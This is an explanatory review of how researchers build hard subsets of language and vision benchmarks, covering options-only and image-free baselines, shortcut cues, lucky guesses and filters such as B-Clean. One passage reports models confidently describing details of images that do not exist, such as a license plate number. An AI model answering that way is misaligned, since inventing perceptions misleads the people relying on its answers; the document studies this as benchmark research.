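In the original evaluation, a neural model called DGEM got 59.0% of the Easy test questions right and 27.1% of the Challenge ones, where guessing gets 25.0%. None of the other systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. But nearly all of them began by searching for sentences similar to the question, so they shared the retrieval solver's weakness.

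Clark and colleagues then ran the retrieval solver on a different collection, made up of 14 million science sentences. Its Challenge score rose from 1.0% to 20.3%, while its Easy score fell from 74.5% to 62.6%. The original Challenge score was above zero because a tie that included the correct answer earned partial credit but still counted as a failure for the split. The solver was making different mistakes rather than getting better at science, since 20.3% is below guessing. A Challenge Set based on the new collection would therefore have contained different questions.

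The new collection did contain most of the necessary knowledge. Clark and colleagues estimate that it mentions something relevant to 95% of the Challenge questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) also found that it often contains enough supporting text, but that simple retrieval misses it.

### ReClor: five models that see only the options

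ReClor contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions, most of them from the entrance exams for American business and law schools. Each comes with a short passage and four options. In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained five language models on the options alone, four times each with different random seeds. They labelled a test question easy if at least one model got it right in all four runs, and hard otherwise. Of the 1,000 test questions, 440 are easy and 560 are hard.

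Each cue is weak on its own. Correct options average 23.1 tokens and wrong ones 21.8, and an option containing "thereby" is correct 56% of the time, but the word occurs only 25 times. Together, such cues let the five models answer 42% to 43% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The models also differed in what they learned. No single model accounts for more than 245 of the 440 easy questions, so a split based on one model would have left a much larger hard subset.

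Here is how RoBERTa-large did with and without the passage and question:

| Input | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| Passage, question and options | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| The same, after extra training on RACE | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Seeing the passage and question as well as the options raises RoBERTa's score by only six points on the easy questions, but by 17.5 on the hard ones. The extra training on reading comprehension exams for Chinese schoolchildren also helped mostly with the hard questions. Both results fit the idea that the hard score depends more on reading.

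The students answered 39 of 58 hard questions correctly (67%) and 24 of 42 easy ones (57%), which suggests that the hard questions aren't more difficult for people. But there were only ten students with ten questions each, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### COPA: giving the answer away with "a"

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests commonsense reasoning about causes and effects. It has 1,000 items, half of them for testing, and each has a premise and two options. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa-large three times on the options without the premise. The model averaged 59.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They labeled the 190 test items it answered correctly in all three runs as easy and the other 310 as hard.

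In one item, the premise is "The woman hummed to herself", and the task is to choose the cause. The options are "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous." With the premise hidden, neither is more plausible than the other. But "a" appears in only one of the options. The same is true of 106 of the 500 training items, and in 57.5% of those the option with "a" is correct. The word "in" also appears only in the good-mood option, and it points to the correct option in 55.3% of the 47 training items where it can help. ("Was" appears in both options, so it is no use here.) If the two cues are independent, their odds multiply:

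$$\frac{0.575}{0.425} \times \frac{0.553}{0.447} \approx 1.67$$

This alone makes the good mood 63% likely to be the answer, so a model can favor it without using any information about humming. A model that has learned many such cues could reach RoBERTa's 59.6% without reasoning about cause and effect.

To disable the cues, Kavumba and colleagues wrote a twin for every training item, with the same options and a new premise that makes the other option correct. The twin of the humming item has the premise "The woman trembled." Each option is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't learn anything from the options alone. They called the result Balanced COPA and trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on both versions. These are the scores on the original test items:

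| Model | Training set | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Balancing the training set nearly closes the gap between easy and hard items. This is better evidence than anything available for SNLI, because the test items and their labels stay the same. If the hard items were more difficult or had worse labels, balancing the training set shouldn't have closed the gap. BERT's gap closed mainly because it lost nine points on the easy items. Its gain on the hard ones is within the variation between runs.

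Balanced COPA is also twice as large as the original. When Kavumba and colleagues used only half of it, gaps of four points for BERT and two for RoBERTa remained. One older method, which relied on word statistics from a large text collection, scored 75.3% on the easy items and 69.0% on the hard ones. It never trained on COPA, so it can't have learned the cues from the training items, and a small part of the gap may have another cause.

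### Lucky guesses

When a baseline guesses correctly, the item leaves the hard subset even if it contains no cue. The rules differ a lot in how often this can happen. Suppose that no item had any cues and that every run guessed independently. Luck would still make some items easy:

| Split | An item is easy if | Easy by luck alone | Actual easy share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | either solver is right | 1 − 0.75² = 43.8% | 66.7% |
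| COPA | one model is right in all three runs | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 38.0% |
| ReClor | any of five models is right in all four runs | 1 − (1 − 0.25⁴)⁵ = 1.9% | 44.0% |

ARC's rule does not exclude lucky guesses, so many of its Easy questions may be ones that a solver answered correctly by chance. ReClor's rule seems much less prone to this problem.

The real protection is weaker because runs of the same model aren't independent. They start from the same pretrained model and use the same training data, so they tend to repeat guesses. The COPA results show signs of this. If RoBERTa had answered 19% of the items from cues and guessed at random on the rest, it would have averaged 59.6% accuracy and answered about 147 items correctly in all three runs. It actually answered 190 correctly in all three.

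Strict rules, like the video filter of Shin and colleagues, can also mistakenly keep an item that contains a cue, because a single wrong answer from the model is enough to keep it. Few such cues seem to remain in ReClor's hard questions, since larger versions of three of the filtering models scored 21% to 25% on them from the options alone, which is about what guessing gives. A full-input score on these questions can therefore be compared with 25%. The SNLI hard subset is different because a hypothesis-only model scores well below guessing there.

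### Where the scores stand now

Researchers still use these datasets but rarely compare their easy and hard subsets. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses ARC's Challenge Set, in English and in Italian translation, to test reasoning. It leaves out the Easy Set, so it can't show the gap in scores between the two sets. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also uses ReClor to test reasoning. No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on ReClor's hard questions, COPA's hard items or the hard questions of Sugawara and colleagues.

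The old gaps therefore no longer hold. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) already described COPA's difficulty in the past tense. Even without seeing the question, language models now score much higher on ARC than the near-random results of 2018.

### Answering without the question

The options-only baselines for ReClor and COPA needed hundreds or thousands of training items. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that large language models can often pick the right answer from the options alone with only a few examples in the prompt. They tested four open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, on the options from ARC's Challenge Set, the exam benchmark MMLU and HellaSwag, an adversarially filtered commonsense dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer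 letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag.

So the Challenge Set, which two full-input solvers had filtered, was still open to models that saw only its options.

The models might have memorized the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave them the question with the options left out, left blank or replaced by four copies of the correct answer, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This rules out memorization of the letters, but a model that remembered only the text of the correct answer would also have done poorly, and could still have recognized that answer among the real options.

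Another possibility is that some options look correct by themselves. Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. If a model accepted the correct option and one other, it got half a point, the average score from guessing between the two. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options.

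A model could use the whole set of options to infer the question. To test this, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They then read 50 cases in which Llama 2 answered an ARC question correctly. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 18 of those questions meant the same as the original. In 50 cases with a wrong answer, none of the invented questions matched the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the successes, but fewer than half.

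Newer models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. With only the options, GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC. (The paper doesn't specify whether the ARC questions came from the Challenge Set.) Reasoning before answering made surprisingly little difference for most models:

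| Model, options only | ARC, direct / with reasoning | MMLU, direct / with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% / 52.9% | 42.6% / 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% / 51.8% | 45.7% / 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% / 53.5% | 46.5% / 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% / 44.4% | 39.7% / 38.9% |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

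To see what the models may have been doing, the researchers sorted 180 written reasoning traces from three models by strategy. In some traces, the model relied on superficial features, such as when it chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, looked for what the options had in common or ruled out false options. One model rejected an option because spiders eat insects, not grass. When a model guessed the missing ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it got the answer right and 9% of the time if it got the answer wrong.

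A model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. The traces passed some checks. For instance, when the researchers added a duplicate or absurd option, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. But these checks wouldn't necessarily catch a model that chose an answer for other reasons and then wrote a plausible argument for it.

### Is it cheating?

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. An options-only filter would remove the item in either case.

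There is good reason to remove an item that a model can answer without the question, because its correct answer doesn't show that it can use the question, however clever its method. This reason is decisive for a reading test, which is supposed to measure reading. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that people can answer without the text, from general knowledge that may well be sound.

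On a science exam, someone who rules out an option because spiders don't eat grass is using knowledge the exam is meant to test, and students with partial knowledge do the same. Using GPT-5 as the filter would remove 56% of the ARC sample. Some of those items have careless options, but others would be removed because of GPT-5's scientific knowledge. The remaining questions would also be a biased sample, because their wrong options would tend to be true or plausible statements.

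A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions from six commonsense and science datasets. They paired questions that had the same two options but different answers, much like the twins in Balanced COPA. A model that looks only at the options can't score above 50% on such pairs. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the pairs as on the original datasets, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order.

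Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the 12 models owed its rank mainly to options-only shortcuts. That seems right, but if all the models relied on the options to a similar degree, their original scores could all be inflated without changing their ranks.

*BenchMarker* proposes a compromise in which three language models see only the answer options, choose an answer, and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. The soda can question would stay if the models had worked out that it was about recycling. Another model judges whether the two questions match. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

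This rule makes sense for ARC but less sense for ReClor or COPA. A COPA option such as "She was nervous" is neither true nor false without a premise that identifies "she", so a model can't use facts to rule it out. The model could still guess a suitable premise, but COPA is supposed to test whether it can connect the options to the premise it was given.

Sometimes the item can be repaired instead. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the one thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

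## How are hard subsets built for questions about images and video?

For questions about pictures, the usual partial-input baseline is given only the question. It often does well because most photographs show ordinary things. In VQA v2, which has about 1.1 million questions, 91% of the training questions that contain the words "what", "color", "is" and "snow" have the answer "white".

VQA v2 was itself an attempt to make such guesses fail. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) describes how it extends an earlier dataset by adding, for almost every question, a similar picture with a different answer. A question-only model can be right about only one of the two pictures, as with the twins in Balanced COPA, so it couldn't score above about 50% if every question had such a pair.

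*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reports that a question-only model scores 49.2% on the older dataset and 44.1% on VQA v2. The pairs in VQA v2 therefore lower its score by only five points, leaving it close to the maximum for any question-only model. Its hard subset would contain about 56% of the validation questions. Any question-only baseline, however good, would leave at least one question from every pair in the hard subset.

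### Rules that combine words and objects

A question-only baseline can't find a shortcut that also uses the picture. To look for those, Dancette and colleagues built a test called VQA-CounterExamples in four steps:

1. Turn each training item into a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detection program finds in the picture, and the answer. The lists draw on about 13,000 words, 1,600 kinds of objects and 3,000 answers. They ignore word order and where the objects are.
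2. Search for combinations that occur together in at least about eight training items.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule, which predicts that answer whenever the other words and objects are present. A rule's confidence is the share of matching training items for which it is right. Drop rules with a confidence below 30%. If two rules have the same condition, keep the more confident one, and drop a longer rule if a shorter one predicts the same answer with more confidence.
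4. Apply the rules to the validation set, and select the questions for which at least one rule applies and every rule that applies is wrong.

One of the rules predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It matches 667 training items and is right for 98% of them. In the validation set it matches 291 items and is wrong for three. In one of these, the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is soccer. Two full-input models, UpDown and ViLBERT, answered "tennis", as the rule does. The question-only model answered "baseball".

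A similar rule predicts "skateboarding" from a skateboard and the words "what", "sport" and "this". It is right for 27 of the 31 validation questions it matches. The question-only model never gave that answer, so all 27 would be in its hard subset, and a full-input model could get every one of them right just by spotting the skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT agreed with the rule on all 31 questions, including the four where it is wrong. (Dancette and colleagues chose this rule from a very large number because the models agreed with it so well, so it isn't typical.)

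A skateboard is good evidence of skateboarding, but the rule is still a shortcut because it doesn't check what the question is about.

The search produced about 1.12 million rules. Around 90% use both words and objects, 50,000 use only words, and 77,000 use only objects. Of the 214,354 validation questions, 63,298 are counterexamples, for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 are easy, because at least one matching rule gives the right answer. The remaining 3,375 match no rule and belong to neither set. HypoNLI uses the same criterion for its hard set, but its patterns come from the hypothesis alone.

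| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among the rules | 42.3% | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| Image only | 23.7% | 1.6% | 33.6% |
| Question only | 44.1% | 11.6% | 58.6% |
| UpDown | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| BLOCK | 63.9% | 32.9% | 77.7% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

These scores give a rough estimate of how many easy questions would remain in a hard subset built from a question-only model's failures. The question-only model gets about 56,000 of the counterexamples wrong, but also about 61,000 of the easy questions. So for roughly half of its hard subset, at least one simple rule gives the right answer, though a model would still have to follow the right rule among the several that apply.

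The full-input models score 41 to 45 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy questions, but shortcuts can't be the only reason for the gap. A yes/no question is likely to match one rule that predicts "yes" and another that predicts "no", and a question that matches both counts as easy whatever its answer is. Most yes/no questions are in the easy set, while most questions with "what", "where" or "why" are counterexamples. These have many more possible answers, so they would also be harder for a model that didn't use shortcuts.

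Some counterexamples also come from mistakes by the detection program, which in one case labeled a scooter as a skateboard. With the dataset's own object labels, UpDown's score on the counterexamples rose from 33.9% to 37.8%. But the two sets of labels cover different objects, so detection errors don't account for all of the difference.

Dancette and colleagues then tested seven debiasing methods on UpDown. Researchers had developed most of these methods to counter question-only shortcuts. RUBi, for example, adds a question-only branch during training so that the rest of the model learns less of what the question alone predicts, then removes the branch for testing. Most of the seven had brought large gains on VQA-CP, a rearranged version of VQA v2 whose answer frequencies differ between training and testing. On the counterexamples, the effects of the seven methods ranged from a loss of 1.7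 points to a gain of 0.5. One method gained 0.45 points there but lost 14.6 on the easy questions.

### Rare answers

Two other tests select questions by how common their answers are, so they need no baseline. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which is built from the GQA dataset. A program wrote GQA's questions from detailed descriptions of the pictures, so the questions fall into groups, such as questions about the color of a rose.

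GQA-OOD keeps the groups in which some answers are much more common than others. The measure is entropy, divided by its maximum for a group with *d* possible answers:

$$\bar{e} = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the group's questions with answer *i*. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common, and GQA-OOD keeps only groups that score below 0.9. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it has at most 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer.

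Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, and the answer is red for 70 of them, pink for 20, white for 8 and blue for 2. The entropy measure is 0.61, so the group is kept. The average is 25 questions per answer, which puts the cutoff at 30, so pink, white and blue count as rare.

The test set has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones. UpDown scored 49.1% on the common-answer questions and 42.1% on the rare-answer questions. LXMERT, the best model tested, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. A question-only network still got 24.0% of the rare-answer questions right, compared with 34.8% of the common-answer ones, so a question-only model doesn't miss every question with a rare answer.

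Kervadec and colleagues checked that models with similar overall scores can differ on questions with rare answers. They trained UpDown once on GQA's balanced training set and once on its raw data, where common answers make up an even larger share. The overall scores differed by less than a point (60.7% and 59.8%), but on questions with the rarest answers the model scored 24.6% after balanced training and 18.3% after training on the raw data.

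They also tested a model that received the correct list of objects in each picture instead of the picture. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This fits the idea that models fall back on cues when they can't work out the answer, as DAM may do on SNLI. If so, better vision would raise scores on rare answers even without any attempt to reduce shortcuts.

Debiasing methods did no better here than on the counterexamples. All three methods that Kervadec and colleagues tried lowered UpDown's score on rare answers, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%. When they kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing, the score was again 42.1%.

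Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, applied the rare-answer rule to VQA v2 in nine different ways, producing a benchmark called VQA-VS. They grouped the same 164,264 questions by the type of question (such as "what color"), by the word most closely associated with the answer, by the most closely associated object in the picture, and by various pairs and combinations of these. Each grouping leads to a separate test set of rare answers. Four of the nine involve only the question, two only the picture, and three both. Here are the scores on four of them:

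| Model | Ordinary test set | Question type | Keyword | Object | Type, keyword and object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDown | 65.2% | 32.4% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 56.9% |
| UpDown with LMH | 56.9% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 33.7% | 55.0% |
| UpDown with LMH-L | 64.0% | 31.4% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 57.4% |
| LXMERT | 72.2% | 36.5% | 52.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |

LMH is a debiasing method that targets cues in the question type, and its variant LMH-L targets the whole question. LMH improved results on the question-type set but worsened them on the keyword set, while LMH-L improved results on the keyword set and worsened them on the question-type set. Neither improved results on all nine sets. We would expect this pattern if a debiasing method mostly removes the cue it targets, but the gains are all below one point. A third variant, aimed at visual cues, didn't help even on the visual sets.

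LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text and used no debiasing method, did best on all nine sets. Pretraining also brought the clearest gains on the SNLI hard subset.

The scores don't show which shortcut a model uses most, because the sets contain different questions. The sets do overlap, though. Si and colleagues report that 79% of the question-type set is also in the object set, and 49% of the object set is also in the question-type set. I haven't seen a similar count for the hard subsets of SNLI.

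### Filtering with large pretrained models

Since 2024, researchers have built most new splits using large models that did not train on the benchmark. They run the models without the images (a blind test) and drop the items the models answer correctly (blind filtering). Usually they publish only the remaining items, so nobody can compare scores on easy and hard items. Because the models did not train on the benchmark, this filtering also leaves shortcuts that a model can learn later, as Shin and colleagues found with video.

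MMStar is one of the best-known benchmarks built this way. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that many questions in popular benchmarks can be answered without their pictures. One asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and another asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, at least six of eight language models answered correctly without seeing the pictures.

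MMStar started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks. Keeping only those that at most two of eight models answered correctly left 11,607, from which three experts chose 1,500 by hand.

The eight models then scored between 12% and 23% on MMStar without the pictures, where random guessing gets 24.6%. The selection rule nearly guarantees scores this low, although the researchers take them as confirmation that the questions need the pictures. If the models repeat their earlier answers, at most two of the eight can be right on any question, so their average can't exceed 25%. The scores of 14 other language models, none above 26.4%, are better evidence that the questions need the pictures.

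A later check of MMStar also found little wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) ran three vision-language models on the benchmark with and without pictures. The models' combined accuracy was the same either way on 20.2% of the questions, not much more than the 17.0% expected if their answers were unrelated to the questions.

MMMU-Pro (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a filtered version of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and other images. One MMMU question shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' organization, and asks which group supported it most strongly. A model can use background knowledge of the Grange to choose "Western farmers" without the cartoon.

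Yue and colleagues had four language models answer each question ten times without the images. They removed a question if at least three of the models were right more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts discarded 70 of these, leaving 1,730.

MMMU-Pro also increased the number of options from four to ten, because models could still answer some questions from hints in the options. This lowered GPT-4o's score with images from 64.7% to 54.0%. In a third version, the model gets the whole question as a photo or screenshot, and GPT-4o scored 49.7%. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option and screenshot versions.

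### Nearly half right without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without the images. GPT-5.1 answered 829 (48%) correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 (50%) and Gemini 3 Pro 772 (45%), even though Yue and colleagues had already filtered the questions.

However, they used the version with four options, where guessing gets about 25%. If GPT-5.1 could work out the answers to some questions and guessed at random on the rest, its score would break down like this:

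$$0.306 + 0.694 \times 0.25 = 0.479$$

It would have worked out about 31% of the answers and guessed another 17% correctly. The same calculation gives 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores don't show how these models would do on the ten-option version without the images.

Even 26% to 33% is high for a filtered set. Part of the reason is that the 2024 filter kept a question even if two of the four models got it right every time. The newer models also know more, and they may have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024.

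Asadi and colleagues also point out that, on all six benchmarks they tested, the models scored more without images than they gained from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 44.6% on MMMU-Pro without images and gained 36.4 points with them. But random guessing would account for about 25 of the 44.6 points, and once those are subtracted, the images contribute more than the text.

### B-Clean

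To compare the three models more fairly, Asadi and colleagues used a procedure they call B-Clean. They ran each model on the benchmark without images, removed every question that any of them answered correctly, and tested all three on the remaining questions with the images. In the terms used for SNLI, they kept only the questions that were in every model's own hard subset.

Besides MMMU-Pro, they applied it to MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of medical questions, and MicroVQA, which is about microscope images. The arrows show each model's accuracy with images before and after the removal:

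| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The only change in ranking on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. After cleaning, they are about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, and these gaps could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

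The MicroVQA scores are hard to interpret. The questions have five options, so guessing would get about 20%, and the models did no better than that even with the images. They may be unable to read the images, or they may be repeating the wrong answers they gave without them. Wrong gold labels would also lower the scores, and the filter tends to keep questions with wrong labels.

Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are only meaningful for comparing the candidates with each other. A candidate that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because B-Clean has removed every question it got right with those answers. A fourth model that also ignored the images, but wasn't a candidate, would get at least some of the remaining questions right by luck. Adding it as a candidate would remove those questions and change the other candidates' scores.

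*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which compares B-Clean with other filters on traffic videos, therefore excludes one model from all filtering and uses it only for evaluation.

B-Clean also has an optional step, which Asadi and colleagues skipped in this comparison. The step trains a language model on the benchmark's questions without the images, then removes the questions it answers correctly. Another of their experiments shows how much this step could matter. They trained a small language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every large vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, although those models and the radiologists could see the X-rays.

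### How much of the filtering is luck?

B-Clean removes a question after a single correct answer from any candidate. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions that contained no cues at all, the share removed would be

$$1 - 0.75^3 = 57.8\%$$

B-Clean removed 75.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro. That is clearly more than lucky guesses alone would explain, but many of the removed questions may still need their images. If GPT-5.1 worked out 31% of the answers and guessed the rest, about 300 of its 829 correct answers were lucky guesses.

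However, the three models tended to get the same questions right, perhaps because those questions contain cues or because all three models had seen them in training. If their correct answers had been independent, only about 250 questions would have remained, given their scores, instead of 428.

As with ARC, COPA and ReClor, the effect of luck depends on the rule. These figures assume four options and independent guesses:

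| Filter | Removes an item if | Removed by luck | Actually removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-Clean on MMMU-Pro | any of three models is right once | 57.8% | 75.3% |
| MMStar | at least three of eight models are right | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Shin and colleagues' video filter | one model is right in all three runs | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | at least three of four models are right in more than five of ten runs | 0.003% | not reported |

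The last two estimates of how many questions lucky guesses remove are too low, because a model tends to repeat its guesses across runs. If each of the four models in the MMMU-Pro filter gave the same answer all ten times, lucky guesses would remove about 5% of the questions. The MMStar estimate is also rough because some of its source questions didn't have four options and some models refused to answer.

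The choice of rule can greatly change how many questions are removed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos, which ask for things that people infer at a glance, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. In a test from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos, and averaged 6.6% over three attempts without them. It passed 67 questions at least once without them, but only four on all three attempts. A rule like B-Clean's would remove all 67, while the rule of Shin and colleagues would remove four.

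Guo and colleagues attribute most of these successes to guessing on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The results are consistent with this, since flipping a coin three times for each of 77 such questions would give about 67 with at least one success and about 10 with three. But not every success was pure luck. When asked what created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, the model answered a flash flood or mudflow, which the question strongly suggests.

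Luck matters less when the questions have no options to choose from. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) first excludes yes/no questions and those containing "or", leaving questions that need a factual answer in the model's own words. It then applies a strict rule like B-Clean's, replacing each image with a white rectangle and removing a question if any of the tested models still answers correctly.

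*Seeing is Believing* (2026) looks for lucky guesses without repeated runs by treating a correct answer as chance if the model gives no option a probability of at least 65%. *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of surgical videos, uses repeated runs, and its guessers include models fine-tuned on the questions without the videos. These models should also catch cues that can be learned only from the benchmark itself.

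### Asking for a guess

The result of a blind test also depends on whether the prompt mentions that the image is missing. If it doesn't, many models answer as though they could see one, which Asadi and colleagues call a "mirage". They gave models 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro described a Texas plate and gave a number.

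They then compared two prompts for GPT-5.1. One presented the question as if the image were there, and the other added that the image was missing and requested a best guess with a reason. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the first prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, while a model told to guess relies on more obvious clues. This is possible, but they had no direct evidence of what happens inside the model, and the prompt to guess also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Memorization may also contribute. All their benchmark prompts named the dataset, and in a separate test with Gemini 3 Pro, naming it raised accuracy without images.

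A filter will probably miss some questions that models can answer without the image, even if it prompts them to guess. It may miss far more if they can refuse, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and keeps the question in the subset. In the tests behind MMStar, Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU without images when given only the question, and 42.4% when the prompt also included two worked examples, which the researchers added partly to reduce refusals. On SEED, another source benchmark, its score rose from 8.8% to 40.7%. The researchers used the worked examples for the open models in the MMStar filter. Yue and colleagues required their models to answer even when the models responded that they needed the image.

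Guo and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-6 Astra not to guess when they tested it without images, and to say so if it didn't have enough information. Its score of 6.6% is therefore probably lower than what it could have achieved from the questions alone.

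## Does filtering with more baselines, or repeatedly, remove the dependence on one baseline?

A hard subset selected with one baseline keeps the cues that this baseline failed to learn. Since 2018, researchers have tried using a stronger baseline, using several at once, and retraining the baseline on the remaining examples to filter again. Each method catches cues that a single weak baseline would miss, but the resulting subset still depends a good deal on which models were used for filtering.

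### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the start of the next one, with four possible endings. For example, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The correct endings mostly come from the real captions, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones.

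A classifier might tell the two kinds apart by style alone. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model write 1,023 endings for each context and chose among them using a method they called adversarial filtering. In each round, they trained a group of classifiers on a random 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. They then replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily rejected with ones that the classifiers rated more likely to be correct. After many rounds with new random splits, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings.

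The filter therefore changed the wrong answers instead of removing questions. It was also mostly a partial-input filter, because three of its four classifiers received only the second sentence. The fourth used sentence lengths and how predictable the context and ending were under the language model.

The best model in the original tests scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%. Models given only the endings scored at most about 43%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because their filters used only stylistic features, mainly from the second sentence.

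BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it still scored 74.8% with the context hidden, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. A hard subset made up of the questions that the best ending-only model of 2018 got wrong would have contained about 57% of SWAG, while one made up of the questions that BERT got wrong without the context would have contained only about 25%.

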